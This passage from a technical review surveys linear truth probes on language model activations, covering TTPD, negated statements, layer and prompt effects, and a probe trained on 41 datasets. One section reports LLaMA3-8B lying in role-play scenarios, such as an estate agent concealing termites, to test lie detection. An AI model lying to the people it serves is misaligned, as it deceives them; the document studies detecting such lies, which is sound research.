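3. Reduce each training activation to two numbers, its projections onto $t_G$ and onto the polarity direction.
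4. Fit a logistic regression classifier on these pairs of numbers, with truth as the label.

"Truth is Universal" compares TTPD with logistic regression on the full activations, CCS, and a mass-mean probe with an added learned threshold. All four were trained on balanced affirmative and negated statements. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over repeated training runs on different random samples.

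| Classifier | Unseen topics | 104 role-played replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 93.8 ± 1.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 79 ± 8% |
| Mass-mean | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 90.5 ± 1.5% |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4% | 73 ± 12% |

TTPD has no advantage over logistic regression on unseen topics, but it does better when the form of the text changes. It beat logistic regression and CCS on conjunctions and disjunctions, neither of which appeared in its training data, and its accuracy was only a few percentage points lower on German statements than on English ones. It reached 98% and 99% on the two kinds of number comparison, with a standard deviation of 1 point, while logistic regression reached 90% and 92%, with standard deviations of 15 and 11 points.

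On balanced data, the mass-mean probe's direction is exactly $2t_G$, as shown above, so it differs from TTPD mainly in having one threshold for both polarities. It scored within about three points of TTPD on both tests, so most of TTPD's success comes from the balanced data and only a little from its extra steps. Similarly, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, TTPD's outputs on a set of yes/no questions were distributed much like those of a mass-mean probe.

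Logistic regression was trained on the same data but did much worse on the replies. Its errors there come mostly from its direction, which separates lies from truthful replies with an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with almost 1.00 for $t_G$. Bürger and colleagues suspect that this is because logistic regression learns the direction and threshold together, while TTPD fixes the direction first. The drawback is that TTPD's threshold often transfers badly. It mislabeled about 200 of the city statements, nearly all of them false statements that it labeled true, although $t_G$ perfectly separates the true city statements from the false ones.

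### What the role-play test can show

The replies come from 26 role-play scenarios that other researchers wrote, each in two versions, with and without a reason to lie. In one scenario, LLaMA3-8B plays an estate agent who must sell a house with a hidden termite problem, and a buyer asks about bugs. In the honest version, the house has no infestation. The model wrote four one-sentence replies to each of the 52 prompts, 208 in all.

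Bürger sorted the replies by hand and described the sorting as sometimes subjective. The headline accuracy covers the 55 clearly truthful replies and the 49 clear lies, half of the total. Another 63 fit no category, for instance because they did not address the question. The remaining 41 were ambiguous, such as one in which the agent admits to "a minor issue with termites about a year ago".

| Kind of reply | Replies | TTPD | Logistic regression |
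|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly truthful | 55 | 97 ± 3% | 91 ± 6% |
| Clear lie | 49 | 91 ± 4% | 57 ± 26% |
| Ambiguous, truthful | 23 | 85 ± 2% | 73 ± 16% |
| Ambiguous, lie | 18 | 59 ± 3% | 68 ± 16% |

TTPD does only slightly better than chance on half-truths, which are probably the lies people most want help detecting. Its accuracy is about 88% over all 145 replies that Bürger could label.

The standard deviations understate the uncertainty because they reflect only the choice of training sample, while the test replies stay the same. Even if the 104 replies were independent, an accuracy of 93.8% would be compatible with a true rate between roughly 87% and 97%. Groups of four replies answer the same prompt, so the range is probably wider. TTPD's lead over the mass-mean probe is three or four replies. Its lead over logistic regression is about fifteen, which is harder to attribute to chance.

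There is also a confound, because the model mostly lied when the prompt gave it an incentive to and mostly told the truth otherwise. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the incentive. Bürger and colleagues checked the honest replies to prompts with an incentive to lie. TTPD classified 82% of them correctly and the mass-mean probe all of them, which suggests the probes were not just detecting the incentive, but there were only six such replies.

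Still, the test requires the activation to reflect a conflict between the reply and its context, which the training data does not contain. The termites exist only in the prompt, so the model cannot rely on memorised facts about them. A direction learned from sentences about cities and chemical elements detected this conflict at well above chance. It remains unclear how well it would do on longer and subtler deception, or with the truthful cases matched to the lying ones.

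### How universal the two directions are

Bürger and colleagues use "universal" in their paper's title to mean both that one direction works for many kinds of statement and that many models share the same two-direction structure. They support the second claim well, with similar results in LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-27B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B, each at its own best layer. In Gemma-7B, however, a classifier could do much better by using $t_P$ as well as $t_G$, so the method does not work equally well in every model.

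Others have since reproduced parts of this. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, recast CCS as a problem with an exact solution and found that truth and polarity share a subspace in Llama-2. In *Social Priors* (2026), a general truth direction fitted on Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative and within negated statements. Across the study's 15 models, the median AUROC on new statements, without refitting, was 0.96, but the median true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate was only 0.50.

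Bürger and colleagues are more cautious about the number of dimensions. They say the truth subspace is at least two-dimensional, and they claim universality only for those two dimensions. They add that other kinds of statements might reveal more structure, which could differ between models.

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) suggest that several directions at right angles to one another can each control whether a model answers "Yes" or "No" to a factual statement. They optimised the directions so that adding one to a false statement produced "Yes", removing it from a true statement produced "No", and neither change had much effect on the model's responses to unrelated instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a direction flipped 100% of the correct answers whether they searched for one direction or for five at once. In Gemma-2-9B, the rate stayed above 97%. Smaller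 models supported fewer directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% with two directions to 27% with five. The directions may not all represent truth, because the search would accept any direction that makes the model say "Yes" or "No", including one for agreeing with the user.

Vicidomini's results are similar. On statements from Counterfact, a single direction had an AUROC of 0.792 and a full linear probe 0.854. On a mixture of Counterfact and TruthfulQA, the gap was wider, with 0.638 for the single direction and 0.841 for the probe. A single direction has to work for all the data at once, which hurts its performance more as the data becomes more varied.

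### Whether true and false are opposites

The equation assumes that a false statement has the same components as a true one, with the signs flipped. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* disputes this. It adds a third class of statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model can't have learned to be true or false. For each of 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, it trains three probes, each of which separates one class from the other two.

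The first two probes point in largely independent directions, whereas they would point in opposite directions if truth and falsehood lay on a single axis. The paper measures this with the pair's effective rank, which is close to 1 when the two directions lie on one line and 2 when they are fully independent. The effective rank was 1.73 for an ordinary multiclass classifier and 1.93 for the paper's own method, which also transferred better between datasets.

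The finding that true and false are not opposites may follow partly from the three-way set-up. Suppose that true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 2), so that true and false are exact opposites. A mass-mean probe for "true against the rest" then has the direction (1, 0) − (−0.5, 1) = (1.5, −1), and one for "false against the rest" has (−1.5, −1). The cosine between them is −0.38 rather than −1, only because both probes also have to exclude the invented statements. The paper's probes are more elaborate, but they have to exclude these statements too. The finding that models represent unknown statements separately looks more secure. It also matters more in practice, since a two-way probe such as TTPD has to label a statement about an invented city true or false and will often do so with confidence.

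The same paper retested TTPD, allowing it to abstain when its confidence was low. The classifier did moderately well within a dataset and transferred poorly to others. This test was harsher than the original because the scoring counts invented statements, which were not in TTPD's training data, and because each probe trained on a single subject, with no other topics to cancel its dataset-specific features. TTPD did well on one measure, which tested the effect of adding its direction to the activation just before the decisive word. This changed the probability of the correct word more than that of a random one. The size of this effect was 0.411, against 0.439 for the paper's own probe and 0.155 for a mass-mean probe. So the direction influences the model's output, even where it doesn't yield a classifier that transfers.

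### Stronger models need the negated statements less

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* hypothesized that a probe's success on negated statements depends mostly on the language model. To test this, it trained four kinds of probe on increasingly capable models, using the affirmative statements from each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics, and tested the probes on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
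|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

"Successful" means only an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low threshold, and the negated sentences contain the same facts as the training sentences. For a mass-mean probe, though, an AUROC above 0.5 does mean that $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$ in the equation, and the table suggests that this becomes more common as models improve. The paper left TTPD out of its comparison partly because, if the affirmative direction and the general direction converge in strong models, TTPD has less to correct.

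Probes trained on both polarities also worked on other kinds of text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the paper trained probes on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on multiple-choice exam questions and trivia answers. They worked on both, and generally ranked exam answers better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. When the model answered trivia questions, 55% of its answers were right. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right, a modest gain. As a control, the paper repeated the basic experiment on one topic with a copy of the model with random weights. The AUROC dropped from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes relied on something the model had learned.

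The balance between the two directions also shifts across layers within a single model. Poulis and colleagues found that $t_G$ and $t_P$ each explain about a third of the truth-related variance at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, but that $t_G$ dominates in the middle layers. They interpret the two-direction structure as a stage in the model's processing.

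## Effects of layer, prompt and task difficulty

Most experiments on negated statements read activations at one layer per model, chosen in different ways. Bürger and colleagues' separation criterion gave layer 12 for LLaMA3-8B, 13 for Mistral-7B, 14 for LLaMA2-13B and 16 for Gemma-7B. Marks and Tegmark chose layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B after their copying experiments. Poulis and colleagues instead trained a probe at every layer, and also varied the prompt and the number of steps needed to check a statement. The layer, the prompt and the number of steps can each change how well a probe transfers as much as a change of training data does.

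### Nine tasks of increasing difficulty

The tasks fall into three groups. Within each group, later tasks take more steps.

| Group | What the statement claims | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Paris is in France | 1,594 |
| Facts | Paris is not in Australia | 1,594 |
| Facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 1,594 |
| Counting | Exactly 2 of 2 listed cities are in France | 2,000 |
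| Counting | Exactly 2 of 5 listed cities are in Germany | 2,000 |
| Counting | Of 6 listed cities, exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece | 2,000 |
| Arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 1,000 |

All six city tasks rely on the same kind of knowledge, so the harder ones don't require rarer facts. The false arithmetic answers differ from the right ones by 1 to 10, so a rough estimate is often not enough to rule them out.

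Poulis and colleagues tested two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion. The probes are logistic regressions on the activation at the last token. Unless another model is named, the results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

### Truth becomes readable at different depths

In early to middle layers, probes for the three kinds of fact and the two-city count reach a nearly perfect AUROC on new statements of the same kind. Probes for arithmetic and the longer counts reach their best scores in much later layers. The model can look up a city's country early but seems to need more layers to work out a sum. The two-city count probably peaks early like the facts because the model only has to check that both cities are in the named country, without counting.

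A layer can give a nearly perfect score within one dataset and still be a poor choice. From layer 4 onwards, the probe trained on affirmative city statements is almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On the negated statements, its AUROC is close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and becomes high only in the middle layers. Picking the first layer with excellent accuracy on affirmative statements would therefore give a probe that ranks false negated statements above true ones.

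The balance between the general truth direction $t_G$ and the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ changes over the same layers. Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variance along each. These shares can be used to check the rule that an affirmative-only mass-mean probe gives a true negated statement a score of $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$. If the two directions are at right angles and the data are balanced, the variance along each direction is its squared length, so the shares can be used in place of the squared lengths. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions is then the $t_G$ share minus the $t_P$ share, divided by their sum.

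| Layer | Share along $t_G$ | Share along $t_P$ | Difference | Implied cosine | Observed transfer to negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | −0.28 | −0.58 | Reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 | 0 | Poor at layer 12 of the related LLaMA3-8B |
| 16 and later | larger | smaller | positive | positive | Good |

The signs agree with the observations, and the implied cosines correspond to directions that go from opposite to perpendicular to aligned, as Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. This is only an illustration, because the rule describes mass-mean probes, while these were logistic regressions, and the shares leave out about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and a third at layer 12.

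The same numbers give an estimate of how many negated statements a mass-mean probe needs in its training data. The probe gets the right sign on negated statements if $2q - 1$ is less than $|t_G|^2/|t_P|^2$, where $q$ is the affirmative share of the training data. At layer 7 the ratio is about 0.26, so at least 37% of the training statements must be negated. At layer 12 the ratio is about 1, so even a few negated statements would give the right sign, though the margin would be small and noise could reverse it. In layers where $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe needs no negated statements.

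Negated training data is therefore essential at layers where $t_P$ is at least as long as $t_G$. At a deeper layer where $t_G$ dominates, a probe can do without it, at least for classifying negations of the facts in the training set. But finding that layer requires some labelled negated statements to test on. It's usually simpler to train on those statements as well, since a balanced training set cancels $t_P$ at any layer.

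This also complicates the finding that stronger models need negated data less. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* chose its layers by the same criterion as Bürger and colleagues. This criterion measures separation within datasets, not whether the datasets share a direction, and Poulis and colleagues found that it favours different layers for different tasks. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from how far along this transition the chosen layer was.

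### Asking the model to judge the statement

In the experiments so far, the model only read each statement. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt made up of the question "Is the following correct?", the statement and then "Answer:". With this prompt, the probe uses the activation at the colon.

Adding the question to the prompt changes the learned direction so much that, for the three factual tasks, the directions learned with and without it are almost at right angles. Three other wordings of the question, including one that asks for TRUE or FALSE, give directions very similar to those from the original wording. Probes trained without the question also don't transfer reliably to activations recorded with it. The single-fact and negated-fact probes perform much worse at some layers, and the counting probes perform much worse throughout, while the arithmetic probes are less affected.

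Asking the question improves transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic has an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three factual tasks without the question and 1.0 with it. The gain is larger for a probe trained on two-step arithmetic, which transfers weakly without the question but reaches 0.96 with it. A version that asks specifically about an arithmetic expression helps less. In the Gemma models, the question mainly improves transfer from counting to facts.

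Control prompts suggest that the improvement in transfer needs both the question and the "Answer:" cue. Removing "Answer:" leaves the direction close to the one learned from bare statements. Replacing the question with a meaningless line of the same length ("Green table running bright.") while keeping "Answer:" shifts the direction, but transfer is about the same as for bare statements. Replacing the final colon with a full stop makes little difference.

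One explanation is that the probe now reads the answer the model is about to give. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the end of a similar prompt directly encode the model's upcoming "TRUE" or "FALSE". This answer would have much the same form for statements about cities and sums, which would explain the better transfer. Relying on it would be a problem for lie detection, since a model that intends to lie may be about to give a false answer. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' outputs, so we can't tell from their results whether this explanation is correct.

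### Statements that take several steps

A probe trained on single facts transfers well to negated and two-fact statements at layer 25, and to two-city counts, but does much worse on longer counts. Training on a harder task doesn't fix this. A probe trained on two-city counts has an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city counts, while one trained on five-city counts reaches 0.82. In arithmetic, a probe trained on one-step expressions does worse on two-step expressions and worse still on three-step ones. A probe trained on two-step expressions has an AUROC below 0.65 on three-step ones.

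The gap between 0.57 and 0.82 is a failure of transfer, because the activations contain a usable signal that the two-city probe misses. More varied training data could in principle close this gap. The gap between 0.82 and 1 remains even with training data from the target task, so adding other datasets is unlikely to close it.

The two-city count is also a weak test of whether harder training data helps. If the model solves it by checking two facts, the probe is not trained on the result of counting. Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list and found that most of the drop in AUROC occurs between two cities and three, with little further loss at four and five. This fits the idea that counting is the obstacle. Training on three-city counts would have been a better test of transfer to five.

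The probes may fail on arithmetic mostly because of the models' limited ability. With the "Is the following correct?" prompt, a probe trained and tested on three-step arithmetic gets only 0.59 at layer 25. The model has to judge the whole expression in a single pass, without writing down intermediate results, and may not have reached an answer by the last token. None of the four models is a reasoning model, which would write out such steps. The harder statements are also longer, so length could explain part of the effect.

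### Rewording the statements

A probe can fail on reworded statements because the direction it learned no longer fits them, or because the model itself no longer separates true from false. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the second possibility by training and testing the probes on the reworded statements, so a mismatch between training and test data can't explain a drop in AUROC.

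They changed statements from four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging the words in the style of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, translating them into French and Spanish, and negating them. Ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters read the results. For each version, Haller and colleagues measured the probe's AUROC and the text's perplexity, which is higher when the model finds the words less predictable:

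$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the tokens and $P$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If a model gave every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10.

On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the AUROC of probes on Llama-3.1-8B started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. It fell faster on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Restricting MMLU to questions the model answers correctly raised the AUROC but left the rate of decline about the same. Adding misspelled statements to a training set can recover only part of the loss, because even a probe trained entirely on misspelled statements does worse.

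Negation had almost no effect on these probes. True and false negated statements separate about as well as affirmative ones when the training data includes negated statements, so Haller and colleagues attribute the failures on negation to the trained probe. This separation also follows from the equation with $t_G$ and $t_P$, since negated statements separate along $t_G - t_P$ whether $t_G$ or $t_P$ is longer. Varied training data can therefore fix the failures on negation, but it can't fully fix those caused by heavy typos.

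The effect of translation is harder to interpret. Haller and colleagues found that it lowered the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B without raising perplexity, but Bürger and colleagues' classifier lost only a few points of accuracy on German statements. Translation errors may explain some of the difference, since Haller and colleagues used machine translations, while Bürger, a native speaker, checked the German ones.

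The choice of layer may also have made the models look more brittle than they are. Haller and colleagues tried six layers, picked the best one for the original statements, and kept it for every reworded version, but the best layer can change with the kind of statement. For most models, the six were layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so none of its middle layers were tried. It had the steepest decline of the ten models on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, and a probe on its middle layers might have declined less.

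### Sentences that come before the statement

Outside experiments, statements usually appear with other text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put other sentences before the statements they probe. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there, and the probe scores a proposed answer. They tested Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo-7B.

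Relevant premises moved the scores in the right direction, even for probes trained without premises. On Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe's average score was 0.50 without premises. With them, it was 0.78 for answers that the premises support and 0.24 for answers that they contradict.

Irrelevant premises also changed the scores. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with unrelated sentences or random letters, then divided the resulting change in score by the change the real premise had caused. This error is 0 for a probe that ignores irrelevant text. If a real premise raises a score from 0.50 to 0.75 and random letters raise it to 0.70, the error is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8.

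| Training data (Llama-2-7B, logistic regression) | Error with random letters | Error with unrelated premises |
|---|---|---|
| Without premises | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| With relevant premises | 0.52 | 0.58 |

For the probe trained without premises, random letters changed the score about as much as a real argument did. Training on statements with premises roughly halved this error, which is the shift from random letters divided by the shift from real premises. Part of the improvement arises because that probe also responds more strongly to real premises. Multiplying the average errors by the average effects of real premises suggests that the shift from random letters itself fell only from about 0.28 to 0.21, so more varied training data helps here, but less than the ratios imply.

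Choosing a different layer doesn't solve this problem, since Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe was accurate but insensitive to the premises. They also moved the activation of a premise in Llama-2-13B along the probe's direction, away from true. The scores of the answers the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and those of the answers it contradicted rose. The model therefore seems to use something along this direction when it combines a premise with what follows, so the sensitivity isn't just a flaw of the probe.

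### Comparing training sets at a single layer

A study that varies the training data at one fixed layer measures the effect of the data only at that layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding negated statements to affirmative ones would turn a reversed probe into a working one at layer 7 but change little at layer 20. Studies at these two layers would both report correct results, yet support opposite conclusions about whether the extra data matters. Bürger and colleagues used layer 12, which is in the transition between the two, where adding negated data still makes a large difference.

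The choice of layer also affects which tasks are useful to pool. At layer 12, a probe trained and tested on one-step arithmetic has an AUROC of only about 0.65, so arithmetic statements pooled with facts at that layer would add mostly noise. A researcher might wrongly conclude that arithmetic is poor training data, even though arithmetic probes transfer well to facts at layer 25.

Fairer comparisons would train probes on each training set at several layers and choose the layer using a kind of statement that appears in neither the training data nor the final test. They would also report the score of a probe trained on the target data at the same layer, as Poulis and colleagues do for five-city counts. Without that score, a low result could mean either that the training data was too narrow or that there was little truth signal. The prompt and the token the probe reads should stay the same throughout,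 because datasets with different formats otherwise differ in more than their content.

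## One probe trained on 41 datasets: the universal truthfulness hyperplane

Most of the experiments so far trained probes on one dataset or on a few sets of short factual statements. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested it on three other kinds. They took the idea from instruction tuning, where training a model on many tasks makes it better at new ones. They wanted to know whether a single hyperplane separates correct from incorrect text on every task. If none does, truth probes may only be fitting quirks of their training data.

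### The TruthfulQA probe

Liu and colleagues first reproduced the failure they hoped to fix. Using LLaMA2-7b-chat, they trained probes on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions, and tested them on eight other datasets. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Average of eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3 | 54.4 |
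| Mass-mean probe | 77.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuned model | 79.5 | 56.5 |
| Asking the model | 63.0 | 63.3 |

"Asking the model" means prompting it with a question such as "Is the answer correct or wrong?" and allowing only "correct" or "wrong" as a reply. The logistic regression probe beat this method by 19 points on TruthfulQA but did 9 points worse elsewhere. The mass-mean probe stayed within about three points of chance on all eight datasets.

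The simplicity of linear probes isn't the main cause. Fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, so it can learn far more complicated rules, yet the fine-tuned model's accuracy also fell by 23 points. Both the probes and the fine-tuned model learned something that works on TruthfulQA but on almost no other dataset.

### Forty-nine datasets and their false answers

The full collection has 49 datasets in 17 tasks, where a task is a group of similar datasets. Eight datasets in three tasks are reserved for testing:

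- short questions answered from memory (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SciQ)
- news summaries (XSum and CNN/Daily Mail)
- choosing the right ending for a passage (Story Cloze, HellaSwag and CoPA)

The 14 training tasks include sentiment and topic classification, reading comprehension, pronoun resolution, paraphrase detection and arithmetic, as well as Azaria and Mitchell's true/false statements.

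A truth probe needs incorrect examples, but many of these datasets contain only correct ones. Liu and colleagues filled the gap in several ways.

| Source of the false version | Examples of datasets |
|---|---|
| The opposite or another label | Movie reviews, yes/no questions, news topics |
| A wrong option that the dataset supplies | SciQ, HellaSwag, CoPA, TruthfulQA |
| Changed data with the original description | E2ENLG (descriptions of tables) |
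| GPT-3.5 changes some facts and writes a new text | WebNLG (descriptions of facts) |
| GPT-4 writes a plausible false answer or summary | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, XSum, CNN/Daily Mail, SQuAD, HotpotQA |

The instructions for TriviaQA, for example, include a sample question about which sport the MacRobertson Shield belongs to, with "Croquet" as the correct answer and "Curling" as a suitable false one. Each dataset has one prompt template and contributes up to 800 training examples, though about ten per dataset worked nearly as well.

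### Choosing the attention heads

Most of the probes described earlier read the whole activation at one layer. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens. LLaMA2-7b-chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 1,024 in all, and each head outputs 128 numbers per token. The method has four steps:

1. Train a preliminary probe on each head's output at the last token, using the pooled examples from all 41 training datasets.
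2. Measure the accuracy of each preliminary probe on each dataset's validation examples, and keep the best one or two heads for every dataset.
3. Keep either all 128 numbers from each head or only the 64 with the largest weights.
4. Join the outputs of the chosen heads into one long list and train the final probe on it.

If it uses one head per dataset and all 128 numbers from each head, the final probe takes at most 41 × 128 = 5,248 numbers as input, and fewer if several datasets share a best head. Liu and colleagues chose the settings in steps 2 and 3 using other examples from the training tasks, so the test tasks did not influence them. Probes on attention heads outperformed probes on whole-layer activations by at least three points.

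The resulting hyperplane lies in a space that combines activations from different layers, so it can't be compared directly with a direction such as $t_G$, which lies within a single layer.

### Results on unseen tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the probe in three settings. When the test dataset is XSum, for example, the cross-task probe trains on only the 41 datasets. The cross-domain probe also trains on CNN/Daily Mail, the other summary dataset. The in-domain probe trains on all 49 datasets, including other examples from XSum. The table gives average accuracies over the eight test datasets for LLaMA2-7b-chat.

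| Method | Cross-task | Cross-domain | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 64.8 | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9 | 62.6 | 67.5 |
| Logistic regression probe | 69.2 | 71.4 | 79.1 |
| Mass-mean probe | 70.5 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.7 | 76.1 | 85.2 |

The second baseline classifies an answer as correct if the model gives it a high enough probability. Pooled training raised cross-task accuracy by 15 points for logistic regression and 20 for mass-mean, compared with training on TruthfulQA alone. This large improvement shows that the TruthfulQA result came mostly from the narrow training data.

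The average hides a wide spread between datasets. These are the cross-task results:

| Test dataset | Asking the model | Answer probability | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 56.8 | 57.6 | 63.9 | 58.5 | 69.9 |
| TriviaQA | 69.9 | 69.0 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| SciQ | 81.7 | 68.1 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 80.0 |
| XSum | 67.0 | 52.1 | 64.0 | 75.8 | 78.7 |
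| CNN/Daily Mail | 66.0 | 61.9 | 80.7 | 71.4 | 85.7 |
| Story Cloze | 65.7 | 57.0 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 72.1 |
| HellaSwag | 56.5 | 49.3 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 73.7 |
| CoPA | 54.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 88.0 |

The mass-mean probe beat both baselines on every dataset except CoPA, but by less than two points on each of the three question-answering sets. CoPA's accuracies are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test set of about 200 examples and therefore a margin of error of about six points either way.

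The mass-mean probe gained only about one point from training on the test datasets themselves, while logistic regression gained ten. The way the mass-mean direction combines datasets may explain this. Suppose each dataset's difference between average true and average false outputs is $d_i = g + s_i$, where $g$ is common to all datasets and $s_i$ is specific to one. If the datasets contribute equally, the pooled direction is

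$$\theta_{mm} = \frac{1}{41}\sum_{i=1}^{41} d_i = g + \frac{1}{41}\sum_{i=1}^{41} s_i$$

If the specific parts have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, their average is only about a sixth as long as any one of them, so the probe mostly follows $g$. Adding eight more datasets hardly changes this average. Logistic regression can instead add weights that help with a single dataset, which improves accuracy in-domain but not on new tasks.

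A difference of averages can work as a probe even though fitted probes can use much more information. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that a single shift between the averages carries most of the hallucination signal in three models with about 7 billion parameters. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance. They studied matched pairs of examples and make no claims beyond that setting.

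### Other models and the fine-tuned model

Liu and colleagues repeated the cross-task experiment on two more models.

| Model | Asking the model | Answer probability | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b-chat | 64.8 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| LLaMA2-13b-chat | 72.7 | 66.1 | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| Mistral-7b (base model) | 59.1 | 64.3 | 72.2 | 77.1 |

They conclude that the hyperplane tends to become more pronounced in more advanced models. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only three models, which differ in size, developer and whether they had chat training. The larger LLaMA model's results point the other way, since the mass-mean probe beat asking the model directly by only 1.2 points. The probe's lead is widest on Mistral-7b, but this is a base model without instruction training, and asking it gave close to 50% on all three sentence-completion sets.

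Better transfer in stronger models fits the trend that *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found for negation, but model family may matter as much as strength. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained correctness probes on one of three datasets, tested them on the others, and compared each probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the more common label. In a Llama model, the probes beat this baseline by 18.9 points within a dataset and 15.2 points across datasets. In the Gemma and Qwen models, the average margin across datasets was negative.

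Liu and colleagues also applied the hyperplanes they had fitted on the original LLaMA2-7b-chat to the fine-tuned version, without refitting them. Cross-task accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2% for logistic regression and from 70.5% to 74.5% for mass-mean, close to the fine-tuned model's own 77.7%. They suggest that fine-tuning made correct and incorrect texts easier to separate along a direction that already existed.

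This is good evidence that the direction survives fine-tuning, but many other directions survive it too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied probes from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version. On four sets of simple statements, the base-model probes either did better than probes trained on the tuned model or trailed them by less than 0.2 points. The base-model probes were trained on narrow statement data, so surviving fine-tuning doesn't show that a direction is universal. The rise in accuracy is more informative, because the fine-tuning had taught the model to judge correctness on the same 41 datasets.

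### Does 70% point to a universal hyperplane?

Liu and colleagues conclude cautiously that such a hyperplane "may indeed exist". Their probe scored well above chance on unseen tasks, and a score at chance would have been strong evidence against the hyperplane. But at 70% accuracy on balanced data, the probe still got three in ten examples wrong.

Liu and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold of zero but not AUROC, so their results may understate how well the direction works. The direction may rank texts well even where its threshold doesn't transfer, as with TTPD on the city statements.

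However, a hyperplane can work on many tasks even if no single feature does. Suppose one head outputs +1 for correct quiz answers, −1 for incorrect ones and 0 for summaries, while another does the same for summaries and outputs 0 for quiz answers. A probe that gives both heads a weight of 1 classifies both kinds of text, even though the model has no common representation of truth. The selection method makes such combinations more likely because it picks the best heads for each dataset separately. The test on unseen tasks is meant to rule this out, since heads that only help with the training tasks should fail on others.

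How much it rules out depends on how new the test tasks are. Two of the test datasets, the short-answer versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, closely resemble training data. The training datasets include long-answer versions of both, in which GPT-4 rewrote the short answers, including the false ones, as full sentences. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* also found that probes transfer well among factual question sets, including these two. The sentence-completion tests list options and then give an answer, as several of the training sets do.

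This overlap doesn't explain the main result. Without Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the mass-mean probe's lead is slightly larger: it averages 72.2% on the remaining six datasets, compared with 65.2% for asking the model. Summaries are probably the least familiar of the test tasks, and the mass-mean probe averages 73.6% on them, seven points higher than asking the model.

### False answers from GPT models

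Averaging over datasets cancels only what differs between them, so a cue that many datasets share becomes part of $g$. GPT models wrote the false answers for several training sets and half of the test sets. If text by GPT-4 has a recognisable style, a probe could learn to classify text in that style as false.

If this were the main cause, the probes should do better on the four test sets with GPT-written false answers than on the other four. They don't do so consistently:

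| Model and method | GPT-written false answers | False answers from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b-chat, logistic regression | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| LLaMA2-7b-chat, mass-mean | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| LLaMA2-7b-chat, asking the model | 64.9 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7b, mass-mean | 76.9 | 77.3 |

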